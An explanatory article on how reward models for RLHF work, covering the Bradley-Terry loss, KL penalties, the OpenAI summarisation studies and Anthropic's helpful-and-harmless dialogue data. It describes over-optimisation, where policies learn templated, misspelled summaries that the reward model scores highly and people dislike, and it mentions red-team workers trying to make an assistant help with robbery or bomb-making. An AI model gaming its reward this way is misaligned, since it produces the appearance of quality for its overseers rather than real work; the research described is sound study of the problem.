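# Reward models for summaries and for helpful, harmless dialogue, and the move to general-purpose reward models

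## What a reward model does in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is, usually with a single number. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily useful. In later training the model, which researchers now call the policy, writes responses, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

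The best-known early reward models for text each learned one kind of judgement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built one that judged summaries, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Anthropic's 2022 models judged how helpful or harmless a chat reply was. Developers have since tried to build single models that can judge replies to almost any request a user might make of a chatbot. The scope of reward models has changed much more than the basic process.

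### Why train a model to judge

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. The rules of a video game provide one, but nobody has a formula for how good an explanation is or how tactful a letter is. People can still tell fairly often which of two explanations is better, even when they could not have written either. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Nathan Lambert treats people's ability to judge writing they could not produce as a core reason why the method works.

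The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text. They wanted to train systems on tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot specify or demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated hopping robot. The team had no reward function for the backflip, so a person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 such choices, in less than an hour, the robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright. The team asked people to compare clips rather than score them because their comparisons were much more consistent.

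The other reason for training a reward model was that a reinforcement learning run may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. With a reward model, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human choices performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, though with 5,500 choices the agents learned most of them to some degree. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

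Human preference data for text is also expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. Once trained, a reward model can score every response in a run as soon as the policy has written it.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. Response A explains that the tree breaks down its green pigment, which uncovers yellow pigments already in the leaf. Response B says the leaf turns yellow because cold air dries it out. A judge reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison. It doesn't show how much better A is, or whether A is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

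The reward model starts out as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Say that, part of the way through training, this number is 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B. To check these scores against the judge's choice, developers need a rule that converts scores into a probability. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

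P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Their difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge picks A. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates each player's chance of winning.

Training then needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The standard loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

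loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The judge chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the judge chosen B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever answer the judge chose. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. A comparison pushes the two scores apart harder when the model gave more probability to the answer the judge rejected, here 0.27, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence have little further effect.

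The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant to both changes nothing, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73% and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because judges only compare responses to the same prompt. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and an answer about leaves that gets 1.2 isn't necessarily better than a piece of code that gets 0.9. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Doubling both scores, to 2.4 and 0.4, would raise the prediction from 73% to 88%, because it doubles the gap between them.

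Raw scores can also look odd. Interconnects' 2024 post *Why reward models are key for alignment* reports the scores a publicly available reward model gave as a sentence was fed to it one word at a time. The fragment "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, while the finished question scored 1.298. Reward models are normally trained on comparisons of complete responses, so there is little reason to expect sensible scores for partial ones.

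The Bradley–Terry model is convenient, but people do not behave quite as it assumes. Because it gives each response a single score, it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that real preferences can be circular in this way when the material is complex, that they drift during labelling and depend on framing, and that they have several dimensions, which the score combines into one. The formula also implies that a judge almost never picks the worse response when the gap in scores is large, but tired people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge had answered at random, which would turn the 73% above into 71%.

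### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. The drawback is that the policy has to generate n responses for each one used.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. An algorithm, which in most of the early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes responses that score better than expected more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for later work. According to Lambert, its developers first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, then trained a reward model using 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

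Without some restraint, a policy can end up writing text that resembles nothing the judges ever compared. The RLHF Book lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the results. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained on this penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

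Here x is the prompt and y the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy generates y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose β is 0.1, response A scores 1.2, and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.30 and the penalised reward is 0.90. Suppose also that a third response, stuffed with confident phrases, scores 1.5, but the policy has become 1,000 times as likely to write it. Its penalty is 0.69 and its penalised reward is 0.81, so response A has the higher penalised reward despite its lower score. With β at 0.02, the order reverses,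 because response A gets 1.14 and the third response gets 1.36.

In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert derives the exact policy this training would produce if it worked perfectly. That policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If A scores one point higher than B, a β of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7, and a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt again changes nothing, because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

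Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The evidence that the penalty improves the final result is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, it did not improve true quality. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

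Most RLHF training still used some form of KL control in 2026, according to the RLHF Book. Training for long tasks with software tools has moved away from it, and Lambert cites GLM-5 and the Kimi models, from two Chinese developers, as examples trained without a KL penalty. Part of the lecture's explanation is that rewards computed by a check, such as a unit test or a known answer, are much harder to exploit than a learned score.

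### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the people whose judgements it imitates see any improvement. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, because an over-optimised policy can score highly on new prompts too. Lambert explains that the problem arises because the score only approximates what people want.

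Selection is part of the mechanism. Suppose each score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error, both following a bell curve. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If the errors have half the variance of quality, each extra point of score reflects, on average, two-thirds of a point of quality and one-third of a point of error. This alone would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so the errors in their reward models must not have fit these assumptions.

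Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised against the small models while tracking the large one's score as the true quality. For best-of-n sampling, true quality followed a simple curve:

true quality gained = d(a − b·d)

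Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is a much stronger test than fitting results already known. Reinforcement learning followed a similar rise and fall but used far more KL divergence, so a given divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods. These results all come from one model imitating another, but Stiennon's team had already seen the same rise and fall in people's judgements of summaries.

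More comparisons help, though with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with up to 300,000 comparisons and a much larger model standing in for the people. They proved, for a simplified setting, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further only in proportion to log M. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a quarter. The measurements agree with the formula's general shape but do not settle its exact form. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root. Linear growth in M fitted badly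 throughout.

Collecting comparisons throughout training matters as well as collecting many of them. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the task. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that these methods also over-optimise, following the same curve that Gao's team had fitted to reinforcement learning.

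### Three ways to be narrow

A reward model can be narrow in the prompts it trained on, the quality its judges looked for, and who those judges were.

A reward model is most obviously limited by the prompts in its training data. One trained only on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts has to extrapolate when it scores computer code. The responses in the training data also matter because language models differ in how they write, so Lambert advises collecting comparisons on the output of the language model being trained, or a close relative of it.

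Judges can prefer different responses to the same prompt depending on the quality they are asked about. A judge who picks answer A as the more accurate answer about leaves might well pick B as the one a six-year-old would follow. Reward models fitted to those two sets of choices would disagree, and neither would be faulty. The wording of the instructions also affects the behavior that training produces. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to prefer clips in which a simulated robot was standing upright, and the robot ended up performing better than it did with choices computed from the true reward.

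Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that a typical reward model pools the preferences of many crowdworkers into one scorer, so it is unclear whose values the model encodes. This matters a great deal when reasonable people disagree, though little for questions of fact. Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers' own labels were probably the wrong standard in such cases, and that developers should hire people from the groups the system affects to judge its outputs. Another language model can also do the judging, which costs less, but its tendencies are liable to pass into the scores.

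Broadening a model in one of these respects does not broaden it in the others. For example, if a developer gathered prompts on a hundred subjects but had the same thirty contractors pick the more polite reply to each, the resulting model would be broad only in its prompts.

A narrow reward model is trained to judge a single task or quality, such as summaries or harmlessness. A general-purpose reward model is meant to judge responses to many kinds of prompt, including kinds absent from its training data. Some general-purpose models return only a number, while generative reward models write an assessment first. The difference between narrow and general-purpose models is one of degree. The OpenAI summary model was trained only on Reddit posts, yet it gave usable scores to summaries of news articles. Even a model trained on comparisons from hundreds of tasks needs testing on any other task before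 a developer uses its scores for training there.

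## Training a reward model to judge summaries

Summarisation was one of the first language tasks for which researchers trained reward models. Most researchers had been using a formula called ROUGE as the reward. It counts how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) from a reference summary written by a person also appear in the machine's summary.

Suppose the reference summary is "The landlord has not fixed the fridge". The summary "The landlord has fixed the fridge" contains six of those seven words, so it scores 86% on the simplest version of ROUGE, which counts matching single words. "My refrigerator is still broken" scores zero, even though only this summary is right.

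### Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with crowdworkers' ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems fairly well when researchers average its scores over many articles. Across individual summaries, however, its rank correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings was below 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good by the crowdworkers' ratings. Reinforcement learning depends on scores for individual summaries, so the policy learns little from a reward that cannot separate good summaries from mediocre ones.

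The team's replacement took the article and the summary as input, with no reference summary. It used BERT, an early language model, to turn both texts into numbers. The team trained a small network on top, using the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier, to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. The correlation with people's ratings rose to about 0.5. The team then trained the same summariser once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward, and asked three readers to rate the results on 20 articles. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles and ROUGE for 15%. With the learned reward, ROUGE scores fell slightly while the readers' ratings rose, which is informative even though 20 articles is a small test.

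Böhm and colleagues also thought that an evaluation metric should work on summaries of different types and genres, but that a reward function could serve a single task.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

The same year, an OpenAI team tried the approach with a larger language model and far more human data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had contract labellers read a text with four possible summaries and pick the best. The team collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts.

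The labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the policy had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. When the labellers compared its summaries with a baseline that simply repeated the first three sentences of the source, they preferred the baseline for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

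The advantage of copying is that a sentence taken whole from an article usually stays true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 and 29 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. The instructions told labellers to mark down invented information and did not mention copying. But accuracy alone does not explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that copying is very easy to check, so a labeller who mainly looks for copying can work quickly. They concluded there was a "mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn" and the one the labellers applied.

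The agreement rates fit that account. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. Chance agreement would be 25%. The labellers may therefore have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. If so, more labels of the same kind would have made the reward model better at predicting the labellers' standard rather than the researchers'.

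The problem was harder to catch because labels arrived continuously while the policy trained, and the system retrained the reward model on them 19 times. By the time quality checks identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers could already have influenced the reward. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect data in batches from then on.

### Choosing the posts and defining a good summary

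Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, designed their 2020 project largely around these failures. They began with about three million Reddit posts that included a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary written by the poster. They chose Reddit over news because reporters put the main points first, so copying an article's opening sentences produces a decent summary. Reddit posts often open with preamble instead.

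The team filtered the three million posts down to 123,169. They removed duplicates and kept only forums that a general reader could follow, so that labellers would understand what they were judging. They also kept only posts whose reference summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long. A longer summary can cover more of a post, so without a limit the policy might have won comparisons just by writing more. The narrow range also ensured that human and machine summaries overlapped enough in length to be compared fairly.

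The filters left a rather particular collection. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships or relationship advice.

The team defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary. The labellers' instructions broke this down into six qualities, in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant that a summary of a post asking for advice should also ask for advice. The instructions included no formula for trading these qualities off, and the team told labellers they would learn how through practice and feedback.

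One comparison shows why it would have been hard to write a formula for judging summaries. A woman whose mother had left when she was 14 posted about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not quite said. The other included only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

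### Training the labellers

New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the incentive to rush.

Before seeing a post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This step exposed gaps in vague summaries that someone who had just read the post could easily fill in. The labellers then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded their confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. Most batches also included some comparisons between reference summaries and the output of one fixed type of model.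 The team used these to check whether the labellers' standards shifted, and found little change.

Labellers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. On comparisons between outputs of one small model, the rates were 77% and 73% respectively, with overlapping margins of error. Across the whole training set, labellers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with Ziegler's 38%, because guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement.

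Much disagreement remained. Where the team had enough repeated labels to check, taking the majority answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, because it preferred more comparisons to more reliable labels. Most of its attempts to discard doubtful data made the reward model worse, and even labellers' low-confidence answers were worth keeping.

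The final training set held 64,832 comparisons. The team collected them in batches, retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far, and drew new summaries from newer policies. In nearly 8,700 of the comparisons, both summaries came from a single policy that the team had trained against an earlier reward model. These comparisons trained the reward model on the kind of text it would later have to score. Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for choosing the sources of summaries, and think a simpler scheme would probably work as well. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses the whole public release of the data, which after some exclusions comes to about 177,000 comparisons of summaries from 81 sources.

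### Fitting the scorer

The reward model started as a copy of a summariser that the team had fine-tuned on the Reddit users' own summaries, which gave it much of the language comprehension needed to score text. The team added the usual scoring layer, with random starting weights, and trained the whole network on the Bradley–Terry loss for one pass through the comparisons. Results varied with the random starting weights and the order of the data, so the team trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on comparisons held back for checking.

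The two main model sizes were 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a separate experiment with models of up to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Three doublings of the data, from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, therefore raised accuracy by only about three points and took thousands of hours of labelling.

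The team initialised the policy from the same fine-tuned summariser and trained it with PPO against the reward model, with the KL penalty. This stage needed no reference summaries, so the team could use 287,790 posts, including those whose references it had rejected as too short or too long.

### How good the summaries were

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate those users, was preferred 43% of the time. The larger policy did even better. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave its summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries and 20% for those of a supervised model of the same size. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included.

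Some of that improvement came from length, since the trained policies wrote towards the top of the permitted range. To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of this form to the labellers' choices:

ln(odds that A beats B) = q(A) − q(B) + c · ln(length of A / length of B)

Here q is a quality score for each policy and c measures how much labellers favoured longer summaries. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term, leaving only the difference in quality. The correction lowered the larger policy's win rate against the references by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

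Measured by shared pairs of words, the larger policy copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model did (46% against 49%).

The paper acknowledges a limitation in the comparison between 61% and 43%. The supervised model learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the policy benefited from thousands of hours of careful judgement by labellers. A fairer baseline would have been trained on summaries that the same labellers had spent the same hours writing, but the team could not afford to produce them. The experiment shows that training on human comparisons can make a model's summaries much better than its original examples, but not whether comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing good ones.

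*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the main result, including how performance changed with model size. It used a single learning rate throughout, whereas the original team had searched for the best setting at each stage. It also lists more than 20 implementation details, which suggests that even a method described in a few lines can depend heavily on choices that papers leave out.

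### What the reward model had learned

The team tested the reward model on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. The figures below show how often each model gave that summary the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93.1% | 97.4% |
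| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The result for swapped roles is impressive because a summary that confuses who left whom uses almost the same words as a correct one, so ROUGE would score the two almost equally. The last row shows a bias that the smaller model probably learned from its data. Most of the training posts asked for advice, so a closing question was usually a good sign, and the model rewarded it even in a forum where people post stories rather than ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was much worse at penalising a title written twice.

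Labellers also made small improvements to existing summaries, and other people judged the results without knowing which version had been edited. According to the paper's appendix, when the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and the human judges preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher 66% of the time and the judges preferred it 76% of the time, so the model undervalued cuts. It could also misjudge a change to a single word. In a story about a woman who smashed her friend's phone, a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the model gave the corrected summary a lower score.

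The larger reward model, trained only on Reddit, was also tested on pairs of news summaries. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The similarity of these rates is limited evidence of human-level judgement, because always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labellers 62.4% of the time, only four points less than the reward model, and the figure for agreement between labellers has a margin of error of more than four points.

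The larger policy also transferred to news articles. Without any training on news, it averaged 5.25 out of 7 for its news summaries, close to the 5.40 of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries had little more than half as many characters. The human reference summaries averaged 5.54, and copying the first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23.

That last result looked like Ziegler's problem again, so the team read 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, the labeller had strongly preferred the copied sentences, mostly for sound reasons. The reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Of the 20 references in those cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. Beating the references on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence of a good summary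 than it seems.

### Comparing the reward model with ROUGE

ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The reward model's agreement also fell on these pairs, but was still 62%. The difference matters because a reward has to keep matching labellers' judgements as the summaries improve.

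The team also used each score to choose the best of up to 2,048 summaries of a post. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by a reward model, and labellers liked the best summaries selected by ROUGE much less.

ROUGE was a weak baseline, however. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) criticises Stiennon's team for leaving out the metrics of the time that compared meaning instead of exact words, and for not using existing collections of human judgements. The criticism is fair, although Böhm's team had already tried two simple measures of similar meaning and found them only slightly better than ROUGE. Stronger metrics, trained on human ratings, were just starting to appear in 2020, and a comparison with those would have been more informative.

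### What happened under harder optimisation

To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. With a strong penalty, the policies stayed close to the starting model and their summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries levelled off and then fell, until they preferred the references to the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

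The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence from the starting model of about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies in the main results. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", then described negative effects on his fitness and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend followed nearly the same template, with the same misspellings, though they still gave the rough gist of each post. Optimisation had produced a style that combined length, detail and a request for advice, and the reward model had not been trained on enough text of that kind to learn that people hate it.

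The problem also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used openly available models to reproduce the later measurements by Gao's team. With best-of-n sampling, its researchers had to make a quarter of the training labels wrong to see the effect clearly, which suggests that noisy judgements make the peak come earlier.

Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to work for any task in which people can compare outputs, such as dialogue, translation, question answering and music. They also suggested, without testing it, that a model trained to predict feedback across many tasks might need fewer labels for each. Later teams tried this by mixing comparisons of summaries with comparisons of chat replies.

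### Later evidence on judging summaries

Recent work has found that ROUGE is a poor guide to summary quality. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 14 automatic metrics and several prompted language models against human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries of texts ranging from short news stories to long legal and scientific documents. Metrics that count shared words, such as ROUGE, correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. Metrics trained for the task, and language models prompted to act as judges, did substantially better. ROUGE is also a poor training signal outside summarisation. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a policy rewarded for its ROUGE score on free-form answers raised that score by only 0.05 over all of training.

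Many developers now skip the comparisons and ask a general language model to score summaries directly. Whether that works better than a model trained for the purpose depends on the quality being judged. Gehrmann tested whether a summary's claims can all be traced to its article, using a large multilingual set of human judgements. A dedicated model trained on data of the same kind had a correlation of 0.59 with people's answers. None of the prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. Those two agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did, so they were probably relying on the same features of the text and would tend to make the same mistakes. Gehrmann leaves the question open, since quirks in the human labels could favour a model trained on them, and more capable models have appeared since. The result is still a good reason to test a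 dedicated model before replacing it with a general one.

Prompted judges can also be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had small open models rate news summaries on a five-point scale, numbered from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. The numbering alone changed how well the models' ratings matched human ratings.

A single overall preference may not capture what makes a summary good. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators rated four qualities separately and then ranked the summaries overall. The annotators found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues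 argue that a single preference mixes these qualities, so polished prose can hide missing content. They argue that this is why earlier studies found machine summaries as good as human ones or better.

Their own data support only part of that argument. Annotators also ranked the human summaries first overall, in 66% to 90% of pairings, so a single judgement did not hide the difference here. The quality of the references is at least as likely to explain the contrast with 2020, when the policy was competing with Reddit users' hastily written one-line summaries. When Liu's team commissioned new summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

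The same five models also judged the summaries, and they favoured the human ones by an even wider margin when the team excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. Including those judgments reversed some of the rankings on individual qualities. A developer who uses a language model to score its own summaries therefore risks rewarding the model's existing tendencies.

Liu and colleagues also question a rule that both OpenAI teams had given their labellers, that a summary should contain nothing absent from its source. Human writers often add true and useful background. The human summaries of science articles scored below the models' average when the team checked claims against the source alone, but their scores recovered when the team checked claims against outside knowledge. A reward model trained under the source-only rule would learn to penalise helpful explanations of technical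 terms as well as invented facts.

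## Training reward models for helpful and harmless dialogue

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic trained reward models for open conversation. People judging a summary can check it against the original post, but those judging a chat reply often have nothing to check it against. Chat requests can also range from a recipe to help with a burglary.

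The team used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let the judges decide what the two words meant. They wanted to test a training method rather than settle how an assistant ought to behave. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one that researchers had checked closely.

### Choosing the better reply, or the worse one

Workers chatted with a language model on a web page. At each of the model's turns, the page showed two replies, and the conversation continued from the one the worker picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

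For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-only task, such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the assistant, meaning they tried to make it behave badly, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery. They then picked the *more harmful* reply. The team reversed these choices for training, so that the less harmful reply counted as better.

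*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail how the harmlessness data was collected. Workers saw two replies on each turn, which gave them twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour, and each choice between replies gave the reward model a comparison to learn from. In early versions, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply. According to Bai and colleagues, some workers found this confusing and made mistakes.

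Anthropic gave workers some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and sending them worked examples. In one example, a worker asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta would cost. A reply that quoted $317 was terrible, because the model had no access to fares. A reply that admitted this and gave a rough estimate was much better. Workers still often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, even though this is about the easiest kind of false statement to check.

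### Light vetting

Most of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. When the researchers first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was quicker to check than judgement. About 30 selected workers then kept in daily contact with the researchers over Slack.

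Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, who supervised their summary labellers closely, Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. It later checked about 320 comparisons and found that its researchers and workers had picked the same reply about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The equivalent figure for the summary data was 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement, but among labellers who had passed a screening test rather than between labellers and researchers.

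The 63% may be somewhat too low. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

Closer supervision would also have been harder than it was for summaries. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found that agreement between workers was a poor guide to quality. The better response was harder to pick on difficult topics, so the workers who asked the hardest questions often got the lowest agreement scores. Dismissing people for low agreement would therefore have favored those who asked easy questions.

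But vetting was light, and some of the data was poor. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and Ganguli and colleagues found workers reusing a template that asked for an insulting word, starting with a given letter, for a given group. Other workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the team did not know whether those workers had the expertise to judge the replies.

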